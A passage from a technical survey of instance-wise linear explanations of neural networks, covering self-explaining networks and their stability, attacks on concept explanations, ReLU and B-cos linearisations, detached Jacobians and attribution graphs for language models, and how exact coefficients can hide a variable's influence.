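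If the weights at every input are also the function's slopes there, doubling every variable must double the output. The function √(x₁x₂) meets this condition for positive inputs. At (2, 8) its output is 4 and its slopes are 1 and 0.25, so the contributions are 2 and 2. The product x₁x₂ does not meet it, because doubling both inputs quadruples the output. With a single variable, the only functions that meet it are straight lines through zero, possibly with a different slope on each side.

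The restriction is even tighter if f is differentiable at zero. Since f(x) = f(tx)/t for every positive t, f(x) equals the limit as t shrinks to zero, which is ∇f(0) · x, a global linear model. A smooth SENN on raw variables that fully satisfied the penalty would therefore use the same equation for every input. In practice, training applies the penalty with limited strength, so the model loses some nonlinearity and its coefficients move closer to the slopes.

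An intercept removes the restriction, with the drawback described above. Learned features also remove it. For any differentiable model f, we can use its output as the only feature, h(x) = f(x), with a coefficient of 1. The penalty is then zero and the coefficient is perfectly stable, but a reader learns nothing because the whole model is inside the feature.

### Results from 2018 and later replications

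Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability by searching near each input x for the input x′ with the largest value of

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

A small maximum means the coefficients are stable. For methods such as LIME and SHAP, they replaced θ with the explanations and h with the raw inputs. For data unsuited to arbitrary small changes, they compared only real cases that were close together.

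SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than every other method tested. The search was less thorough for the other methods, with 40 evaluations for LIME and 200 for the rest, which can only have made them look more stable. When the researchers added faint noise to a digit, an ordinary network's predicted probability for its class changed by at most 0.0001, but the other methods' explanations changed visibly.

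The measure has a weakness when the features are learned. Multiplying every concept by 10 and dividing every coefficient by 10 leaves all predictions and contributions the same, but makes the ratio 100 times smaller.

The stability penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at its strongest setting. On records labelled with COMPAS risk scores, SENN reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. The researchers had removed records whose label differed from that of at least 80% of otherwise identical records, which makes the task easier for both models. On CIFAR-10, SENN reached 78.56%, about nine percentage points below what IMN reached in 2024.

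A reviewer of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's paper objected that computing the coefficients with a neural network only moves the uninterpretable part elsewhere. The reviewer added that limiting how much the coefficients change between nearby inputs makes the model interpretable only very close to the current input, while people want to compare that input with the rest of the data.

Elbaghdadi, Hussain and two other graduate students later rebuilt SENN from scratch. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, they report accuracy similar to the original's (98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, according to their code repository). But strengthening the penalty reduced accuracy considerably more than the original paper had reported, and they rarely found an explanation that made sense. They blamed the learned concepts in particular, because a single concept can mix several properties, such as thickness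 and roundness.

### An attack through the features

The penalty and the stability measure both concern the coefficients, but Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the concept encoder. They used the original code to train a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits. They then searched for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel to an image of a 9 that would bring its concept values close to those of a 2 without changing the predicted digit.

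The attack worked. The network still classified the image as a 9, but the concepts in its explanation looked like those of a 2. The coefficients hardly changed, which surprised the researchers, who had expected them to respond as if the image showed a 2. Across the test set, the distance between an attacked image's concepts and those of some digit from another class was typically smaller than the distance between the concepts of two unaltered images from the same class.

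They also attacked PrototypeDL, a network whose features are distances to 15 learned example images. Its coefficients are the same for every input, so it is a global linear model in its features and has a perfect stability score of zero. But the attack still made an image of a 2 closest to an example of a 0, while the network continued to classify it as a 2.

Even if the coefficients are stable, an attack can change the explanation by changing the features. Suppose two features both have a coefficient of 1, and an attack changes their values from 5 and 1 to 1 and 5. The output is still 6, but the feature that contributed most now contributes least. In general, if the coefficients stay fixed, any change in the features that is orthogonal to them leaves the output unchanged. With 12 concepts and 10 digit scores, the concepts can move in at least two independent directions without changing any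 score. They can change in far more ways if only the winning digit has to stay the same.

The stability measure cannot detect such an attack either. It divides by the change in the features, so a large jump in the features makes the coefficients look more stable.

Zheng and colleagues suggested limiting how fast the features can change with the raw input, or training the encoder on attacked images. Günther, Höhn and Schnuck tried the first approach in *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They also trained the encoder to give similar concepts to images of the same digit and different concepts to images of different digits. A milder version of the attack, with changes of up to 0.2, often succeeded against an ordinary SENN but rarely against theirs, which was 99.03% accurate. Their method protects the concepts from small changes to the image but does not make them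 easier to understand.

Two papers from 2026 study the same weakness in related models. *Interpretable but Fragile?* measures changes in concepts separately from changes in predictions, and *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* adds a training penalty meant to make attacks on concepts harder.

Stable coefficients also do not guarantee a stable prediction. Lee and colleagues point out that a stable gradient can still be large, in which case a small change in the input has a large effect. In *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness*, Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov (2025) reduced a SENN's accuracy on digits to below the 10% expected from guessing, though this took changes of about half the pixel range.

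### When coefficients should change abruptly

Stability is not always desirable. The original MELD score does not change with creatinine below 1.0, but just above 1.0 it rises by about 9.5 points per milligram per decilitre. The correct slopes for two patients with values of 0.99 and 1.01 are therefore 0 and about 9.5. A stable explanation that gave both patients a slope of 4.7 would be wrong for both.

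*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that an unstable explanation may reflect a real change in the model nearby, and that a method that gives the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable, however wrong it was. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also warns that minimising only an explanation's sensitivity leads to a constant, trivial explanation.

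The case for stable explanations is strongest where the model itself changes little. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably within small neighbourhoods for a small neural network. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, it must describe the model badly somewhere nearby. It is therefore sensible to require that an explanation not change much faster than the model does.

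*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves for several explanation methods, including SHAP, that smoother models guarantee more similar explanations for similar inputs. Stability also depends on the explanation method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compares three accurate networks for chest X-rays. InceptionV3 was the most stable under one method for highlighting image regions, while DenseNet201 was the most stable under another.

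A SENN computes its prediction from the equation, so the penalty changes the model as well as the explanation. A strongly penalised SENN that had to learn MELD from the raw blood values could not closely fit the corner at 1.0. Its coefficients would describe its behaviour well, but its scores would be less accurate. Smoothing a surrogate's explanation does not change the model's predictions, but it makes the explanation a less accurate description of the model.

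How stable an explanation should be also depends on what the reader wants to do with it. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) is about explanations for people who want to know how to change a decision. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some continuous models, no explanation can both vary continuously with the input and always point towards a change that would help.

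Suppose a model computes x², and a user wants to raise its output by 2 but can move x by at most 2. The user has to move left if x is below −0.5 and right if x is above 0.5. In between, either direction works. An explanation that changes continuously from "left" (negative) to "right" (positive) must be zero at some point between −0.5 and 0.5, where it gives the user no direction even though both would work.

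Their practical example is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. If both are equally bright, the user could fix the picture by making the background lighter or darker. But all the slopes are zero, so gradient-based explanations show a blank map.

Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability in such cases, because the explanation is meant to help the user. They also suggest listing all the useful directions instead of one, or explaining the decision in terms of new features in which the model is linear. MELD's feature map is an example of the second suggestion, since its creatinine feature has the same coefficient on both sides of the corner.

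## Rewriting trained neural networks as linear for one input

Self-explaining networks have to be designed and trained as such. Most developers train for accuracy alone, but many of their networks can still be rewritten, for any single input, as a linear equation that gives exactly the same output. Finding this equation doesn't require retraining or a surrogate model. Its usefulness as an explanation depends on what makes the network nonlinear.

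### Units that are on or off

The simplest case is a network of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), the units from earlier sections that replace negative sums with zero. Such a network is *piecewise linear*: its inputs fall into regions, and one fixed linear equation describes the network throughout each region. This one has two units:

f(x) = 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂)

At (3, 1), the two sums are 2 and 4. Both are positive, so the units pass them on unchanged, and the network computes 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂), which is x₁ − 3x₂. The coefficients are (1, −3) and the output is 0. At (1, 3), the first sum is −2, so the first unit outputs zero. Only −(x₁ + x₂) is left, so the coefficients are (−1, −1) and the output is −4.

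| First unit | Second unit | Equation | Example input | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x₁ − 3x₂ | (3, 1) | 3 and −3 | 0 |
| Off | On | −x₁ − x₂ | (1, 3) | −1 and −3 | −4 |
| On | Off | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | (1, −3) | 2 and 6 | 8 |
| Off | Off | 0 | (−3, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

An input's *activation pattern* is the list of which units are on and which are off, and all inputs with the same pattern form an *activation region*. The input (3.5, 1) is in the same region as (3, 1), so the same equation applies and correctly gives 0.5. Between (3, 1) and (1, 3), the first unit switches off and the coefficient of x₁ changes sign.

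Deeper networks work the same way. With two layers of units, the coefficients are

θ(x) = W₃ S₂(x) W₂ S₁(x) W₁

Each W is a table of weights. Each S(x) is a table with a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying by it sets the units that are off to zero. Multiplying all these tables together gives one list of coefficients.

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give the coefficients and the intercept for any number of layers. They also show that every region is convex, so if two patients have the same activation pattern, any weighted average of their data has it too. Their toy network has two inputs and two layers, and only 22 of the 64 patterns that its six units could form occur. Different patterns can give the same equation. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that a network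 may compute the same function in several adjacent regions if a whole layer is off.

A person could read 22 equations, but the number of regions can grow very quickly as networks get larger. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore extract equations only for regions that contain training data. Even then, they found that networks with more weights than they need have many regions with a single training case, or with cases of only one class. The equation for such a region is exact, but there is little data to check whether it reflects a real pattern. To address this, they merge neighbouring regions that have similar equations and attach the tiny regions to their nearest neighbours. This produces a simpler model that no longer matches the original exactly.

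### How much the intercept decides

Engineers call a unit's own intercept its *bias*. Suppose the second unit in the example computed max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (3, 1) the coefficients would still be (1, −3), but the equation would gain an intercept of +1. That intercept would disappear wherever the second unit is off. The equation's intercept therefore depends on the activation pattern, even though each unit's bias is constant.

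Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, measured how much this matters in image networks. They write each prediction as F(x) = W · x + b, where both W and b depend on the image. Other common parts of these networks also fit this form. For example, a step that keeps the largest of several values becomes a row of zeros with a single 1 for the value it kept. Li and colleagues classified images using only W · x or only b.

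| Network and images | W · x alone | b alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 99.3% | 16.0% | 99.2% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 25.0% | 86.9% | 92.2% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 15.8% | 63.3% | 79.1% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5.6% | 58.9% | 76.7% |

For the digits, the pixels' contributions make up nearly all of the prediction. For the larger networks, the intercept alone gives the correct class far more often than the pixels' contributions alone. This is possible because the intercept changes with the activation pattern, which depends on the image. A map of the contributions W · x would leave out what the intercept adds to the prediction. The pixels' contributions, like any contributions, also depend on which pixel value is defined as zero.

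In these networks, the biases come mainly from *batch normalisation*, which rescales and shifts values inside the network. Li and colleagues suggest training without it. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) describes networks with all biases held at zero. The equations for these networks have no intercept, and the coefficients equal the slopes, as they must for any function that doubles when all its inputs double.

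Arcadia's researchers trained such a network on simulated genetic data. They recovered the average effect of each gene variant by averaging the coefficients over all test cases. This average hides interactions, so they also took pairs of gene locations and averaged separately for each combination of variants, which showed how the effect of one variant depended on the other. This worked because they knew which groups to compare, and people who study image networks usually don't know that.

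### B-cos networks

Removing the intercept doesn't make the coefficients readable. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, point out that the equations of ReLU networks are accurate summaries, but people generally can't make sense of them, and they do badly in quantitative tests of explanations. The three researchers therefore changed the units, so that training pushes the weights to resemble the inputs they respond to. A B-cos unit computes

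(ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the unit's list of weights, scaled to length 1. The cosine is 1 if the weights and the input point in the same direction, and 0 if they are at right angles. The designer chooses the number B, and B = 1 gives an ordinary linear unit.

If B = 2 and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5, a unit with the weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input and outputs 5. A unit with the weights (1, 0) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs only 1.8. A unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and equals it only when the weights are perfectly aligned with the input. Training raises the scores of correct classes, and in this design it can do so by turning the weights towards patterns typical of each class.

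For a given input, every cosine is a fixed number, so each layer is a matrix of coefficients. Multiplying these matrices gives f(x) = W(x) · x, with no intercept. The coefficients in W(x) are not slopes. The unit with weights (1, 0) gives x₂ a coefficient of zero, but raising x₂ from 4 to 5 lowers the unit's output from 1.8 to 1.54 because the angle between the input and the weights grows.

Black pixels normally have the value zero, so they could not contribute to such a sum. Böhle and colleagues avoid this by describing each pixel with six numbers: the amounts of red, green and blue, and one minus each amount.

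Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, report that their best B-cos networks classify more than 80% of ImageNet images correctly, about as many as ordinary networks of the same kinds. A larger B improves the explanations but reduces accuracy, which fell on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% with B = 1.25 to 92.4% with B = 2.5. Böhle and colleagues tested the explanations by arranging images of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the positive contribution to a class came from the image of that class. The B-cos explanations did better than the other methods for every type of network tested.

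*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) extends the design to networks that process graphs, such as molecules. In one test, the label depends on a ring of six carbon atoms and two halogen atoms attached to it, so the correct explanation is known. The B-cos contributions matched the correct parts of the graphs better than the competing explanations did, though the design slightly reduced accuracy.

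### Why a transformer has no regions

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called its *embedding*. It then processes these lists in many layers. Most layers have an *attention* block, which moves information between tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small neural network that processes each token separately.

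An attention block consists of several *heads*. For each token, a head computes a weight for every token it can draw on, then takes the weighted sum of transformed versions of those tokens. The weights come from scores, which are computed by multiplying numbers from one token by numbers from another. The result is not piecewise linear, because the weights change with every small change in the embeddings, whereas a ReLU multiplies its sum by a factor of 1 or 0 that stays the same throughout a region.

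But they are still factors, and each has a single value for a given text. Holding them at those values (freezing) makes the rest of the computation linear.

| Part | What it computes | What to freeze | What stays linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated unit | z times a gate that depends on z | The gate | z |
| Normalisation | x divided by a measure of its size | The size | x |
| Attention | Attention weights times transformed tokens | The attention weights | The transformed tokens |

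Swish, a common gated unit, computes z/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 2, its gate, 1/(1 + e^(−2)), is 0.881 and its output is 1.762. Freezing the gate at that value gives 0.881 · z, which matches Swish at z = 2 but gives 1.938 at z = 2.2, where Swish gives 1.981. Normalisation differs even more from its frozen version. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change its normalised version, because the size it is divided by doubles too, but if that size is frozen, the output doubles.

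### One matrix per token

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applies this to complete language models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text. Its output is a list of numbers, the predicted embedding, from which the model determines the next token.
2. Mark the gates, the normalisation sizes and the attention weights as constants in the software that calculates rates of change. The output stays the same.
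3. Calculate the rate at which each output number changes with each number in the input embeddings. This gives one table of coefficients, or matrix, per token, which Golden calls the *detached Jacobian*.
4. Multiply each matrix by its token's embedding and add up the results.

The formula is y = Σᵢ Jᵢ xᵢ, where y is the predicted embedding, xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token and Jᵢ is that token's matrix. It has no intercept because the models' linear layers have no biases. Golden tested models of up to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, as well as several others. The sum reproduced the predicted embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is about the size of rounding error. When the matrices held the ordinary rates of change, computed with nothing frozen, the sum was far from the predicted embedding.

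This precision confirms that the algebra and the code are right, but not that the coefficients mean anything, since the sum is exact for any correctly frozen factors. Llama's gated units, for example, multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Either one can be frozen to give an exact equation in terms of the other, just as (x₂, 0) and (0, x₁) are both exact coefficients for the product x₁x₂.

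The matrices are also too large to read. In Llama 3.2 3B each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each token's matrix has more than nine million coefficients. Golden therefore splits each matrix into directions, each of which detects one pattern in the input embedding and adds one pattern to the output with a certain strength. A few directions account for nearly all of a matrix's effect. The *stable rank* measures how many directions matter, and is 1 if there is only one. Over 100 short phrases, it averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, although in Llama that token only marks the start of the text.

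Golden then looked for the words whose embeddings are closest to these directions. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama predicts "most". The strongest output directions correspond to "most" and "first", and the input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and some words with no clear connection to the text. In a similar analysis of Qwen 3 14B, later layers gave "highway" and "exit" but also "Saddam" and "Elvis".

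In another experiment, Golden took the matrices from the middle of a model processing "The Golden Gate" and blended their effect into its processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. So the matrices carry the concept, at least in these pilot examples, but that doesn't mean they correctly explain why the model made its original prediction.

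The main limit, which Golden states clearly, is that the equation holds only at the input itself. A short distance away the matrices are extremely different, so Golden calls the models *pointwise linear*. Golden argues that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are always words and nobody needs to know what happens between two embeddings. That seems right, but people do want to know what would happen if one word were different, and they have to run the model again to find out.

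### Cross-layer transcoders

One way to make the result more readable is to stop at intermediate features instead of going from input to output in one step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this in *Circuit Tracing*. They freeze the attention weights and the normalisation sizes, as Golden does, but replace the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that reproduces the MLPs' outputs through a small number of active features.

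A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*, and every block adds its output to this list. The transcoder has its own features for each layer. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the values of that layer's features are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

E_ℓ, the *encoder*, is a table of weights. JumpReLU keeps a value if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The features of a layer contribute to the MLP output of their own layer and of all later ones, so the reconstructed output at layer ℓ is

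ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

where each D is a *decoder*, the table of weights with which one layer's features contribute to a given output. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first term is the error compared with the real MLP outputs y_ℓ. In the second, aᵢ is the value of feature i in layer ℓ, dᵢ is the list of all its decoder weights, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, a feature's penalty hardly grows once the feature is strongly active, so the second term is roughly a count of active features.

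Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

When the researchers replaced the research model's MLPs with the transcoder alone, the most likely next token matched the original model's in about 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which makes agreement less likely. Agreement can be much higher on easier or narrower material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found 98.7% agreement for a small language model on the prompts of one task. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision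 Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that replacing only the last layers worked well, but replacing all layers for all parts of the image made the results worse.

### From features to a graph

To explain one prediction, Ameisen and colleagues correct the remaining errors by adding a constant for each token and layer, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's version. They also reuse the attention weights and normalisation denominators from the original model's run. The resulting *local replacement model* matches every internal value and output of the original on this text.

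This match is guaranteed however good or bad the features are. If the transcoder's features were all zero, the constants would contain the complete MLP outputs and the match would still be perfect. The important measure is how much the features contribute compared with the error terms.

The researchers draw the local replacement model as an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the embeddings of the tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

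A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the value of the source feature, and the weight w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of s on the input to t, summed over all paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edge is therefore a contribution in the usual sense.

The edges into a feature add up to its *pre-activation*, the number that JumpReLU compares with the threshold:

h_t = Σ_s a_s · w(s→t)

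This follows from how the network is built. The residual stream is the sum of everything earlier parts have added to it. With attention and normalisation frozen, each part's output reaches the target through fixed multiplications. The target's encoder then computes a weighted sum of the result, which can be split into a separate contribution from each part.

The graph as a whole is not one linear equation, because the threshold stays nonlinear even though each step between features is linear. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives 3 from one source, 0.8 from a token's embedding and −0.3 from an error term. Its pre-activation is 3.5, which is above the threshold, so the feature takes that value. Removing the first source leaves 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature drops to 0. The feature therefore changes by 3.5, although the edge from that source had a value of only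 3.

Complete graphs can have millions of edges. The researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several paths. One computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98. The first digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91.

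### How well the graphs predict interventions

The local replacement model could match the original perfectly on one text and still work differently. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside the original model and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. For 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

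They also made the same changes in both models and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

These tests are somewhat easier to pass than they look. The researchers froze attention in the original model too, so they didn't test effects that work by changing attention. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is also almost certain to match. The later effects are the informative test, and they match less well. I would trust a graph's individual steps more than a long chain of them.

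One reason is that a transcoder can take fewer steps than the original model. For the puzzle "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen kept activating one another. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model does use the chain.

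Later papers often report two scores for such graphs. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error terms. The *completeness score* measures how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from error terms. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reached about 0.8 and 0.95, respectively, on two small language models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which chooses the active features in a new way, reached 0.617 and 0.902 on its own set of 100 prompts.

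*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that the replacement score measures only how well the features reconstruct the MLP outputs, not whether the whole replacement model behaves like the original. Transcoders matched the original model's behavior substantially less well than sparsified MLPs, which keep the model's own units but let only a few be active.

### What frozen attention hides

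An attribution graph shows what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this answer to the earlier word "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word instead of another, which is the interesting question.

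The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945, the year next to that letter, as the right answer. The researchers found many cases where this made their graphs essentially useless.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. Before the scores become attention weights, each one is a product of two residual streams, one from the token that is looking (the *query*) and one from the token it might look at (the *key*). If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

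score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ · m(i, j) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ is the value of a feature at the query, aⱼ is the value of a feature at the key, and m(i, j) is the head's fixed weight for that pair of features. This is again a weighted sum, but each feature in it is now a product, aᵢaⱼ. With 100 active features at the query and 100 at the key, the sum has 10,000 terms.

For "Aunt Sally", the important pairs showed heads attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for aunt and uncle names from "Sally" in only the relevant heads' scores, Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested typical names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the correct option.

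Another example shows that the step that determines the answer can happen in attention. Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer get much of their input from fairly general features on the word "banana", but through different attention heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" if the colour fits, and another if it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the inputs to these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "yes" to "no". A graph with frozen attention would show the information arriving from "banana" but not the comparison that decided the answer.

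Other researchers split attention scores differently. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the few directions in the tokens' embeddings that cause a head to attend. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the model's weights into parts and writes each attention score as a sum over pairs of these parts. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) rates how strongly each part of a model affects another part's attention, and compares these ratings with the effects of 156 interventions in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

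A token can receive a high attention weight because its own score is high or because all the others are low, so explaining its score doesn't fully explain its weight. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions for every token, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered by reducing the attention a token receives.

Their method also loses some of the linearity that made the original graphs attractive. To tell which head carried which information, they use features from sparse autoencoders, which describe the residual stream after each layer, instead of features from transcoders, which replace the MLPs. The steps between features then pass through the real MLPs and are no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only very close to the text they calculated it for.

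## What the coefficients show and what they leave out

People often use a model's coefficients to answer questions that go beyond a single prediction. A regulator may ask whether a lender's model used ethnicity, an applicant may ask what would raise a score, and a doctor may ask which measurements are linked to a disease. All three can draw wrong conclusions from an equation that gives the model's prediction exactly, though for different reasons.

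### A variable with no term of its own

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by their income in thousands of dollars and accepts everyone who scores at least 80. The score is 2 × income in the northern postcode and 1 × income in the southern one.

| | Postcode | Income | Coefficient of income | Contribution of income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | 50 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben | South | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

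Both equations are exact, and the bank uses them to make its decisions. Postcode has no term in either equation and therefore no contribution, but moving Ana to the south would cut her score from 100 to 50. In Ben's equation, his whole score comes from his income, although the bank would have accepted him with the same income in the north.

The missing influence appears when we write out the difference between the outputs for two inputs, x and x′:

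f(x′) − f(x) = θ(x) · [h(x′) − h(x)] + [θ(x′) − θ(x)] · h(x′) + [b(x′) − b(x)]

The first term is the change that the equation for x predicts. The second and third are the effects of switching to new coefficients and a new intercept. If Ana moves, her income stays the same, so the first term is zero. The second is (1 − 2) · 50 = −50, which is the whole change.

If most applicants from one ethnic group live in the south, the model puts them at a disadvantage, but an auditor who looks just at the contributions will see only income. Adding the postcode as a feature with a coefficient of zero would not help. A lender could even hide the use of race this way. Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP with classifiers whose explanations were wrong. Here the explanation is the equation that makes the decision, so checking that it matches the model would not expose the problem. The auditor has to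 change the postcode, keep the income fixed and run the model again, or compare the coefficients that different groups receive.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* warns that a prediction can depend on a feature whose coefficient is zero, because the feature can still affect which training cases TICL³ retrieves and which coefficients it fits. The variant that often sets every coefficient to zero is an extreme case, because its predictions then differ only through the intercept. In *NIMO*, the formula for a feature's marginal effect includes a separate sum for that feature's influence through the coefficients of other features. Attribution graphs with frozen attention similarly leave out whatever determined the attention weights.

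### Separating the context from the features

Deciding in advance which variables may affect the coefficients can make this influence visible. *The Contextual Lasso* (Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn, 2023) divides the inputs into explanatory features, which have terms in the equation, and contextual features, which determine the coefficients. Contextual Explanation Networks make the same division. In the loan example, income is explanatory and the postcode is contextual. For a fixed postcode, the coefficient on income correctly predicts the effect of any change in income. Thompson and colleagues consider models of the form x · β(x) difficult to interpret. In these models, the same variables are both explanatory and contextual.

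Their model can also drop features. A neural network computes a coefficient for every feature from the context. A final layer then moves all the coefficients towards zero by the same amount, setting any that would cross zero to exactly zero. The model limits the average size of the coefficients over the training data, so it can use many features in one context and none in another. It is named after the *lasso*, a linear regression with an L1 penalty.

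To model apartment prices in Beijing, the researchers used longitude and latitude as the context. In the inner city, a higher floor lowered the price per square metre, probably because older buildings there often have no lift. Further out, the coefficient for floor was mostly zero.

They also predicted the energy use of a house in Belgium from 25 temperature, humidity and weather readings, with the time and date as the context. The contextual lasso's squared error was 36% of the error of a constant prediction. An ordinary neural network reached 43%, and the lasso, which uses the same coefficients at all times, reached 69%. The contextual lasso used 2.8 readings on average, compared with 11.6 for the lasso.

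Between 10 pm and 6 am, every coefficient in the typical equation was zero. This is plausible, since little happens in a house at night. But the prediction then comes entirely from the intercept, which depends on the time and date, so a list of contributions would be empty.

A third test used voice recordings to predict the progression of Parkinson's disease, with age and sex as the context. The model's error was 11% of the error from a constant prediction, compared with 26% for the best competing method. However, the 5,875 recordings came from only 42 patients, and the researchers split the recordings at random. Age and sex may nearly identify a patient, so part of this accuracy could come from recognising patients who also appear in the training data.

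Thompson and colleagues know of no definitive rule for dividing the variables. They recommend making a variable explanatory if people need to interpret its exact effect. A bank that must account for the effect of postcode should therefore give postcode its own term and keep it out of the network that computes the coefficients.

### Restricting or explaining the coefficients

A defender of instance-wise linear models could correctly reply that the rule that produces the coefficients can itself be restricted or explained, but doing either has drawbacks.

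The simplest restriction is to withhold a variable from the network. NIMO can learn such restrictions through a penalty that pushes all of a feature's weights in the network's first layer to zero together. In its toy problem, the irrelevant third variable dropped out this way, so it could not influence any coefficient. Withholding a variable lowers accuracy if the variable matters, and other variables can still stand in for it, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

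Designers can also restrict the signs of coefficients. In the Beijing example, Thompson and colleagues required the coefficients for lifts and renovations to be zero or positive. A reader then knows, without studying the network, that neither can lower the predicted price anywhere in the city. But designers have to know the right sign in advance, and a wrong guess makes the model less accurate. The dictionary in a Contextual Explanation Network similarly limits the coefficients to a known range.

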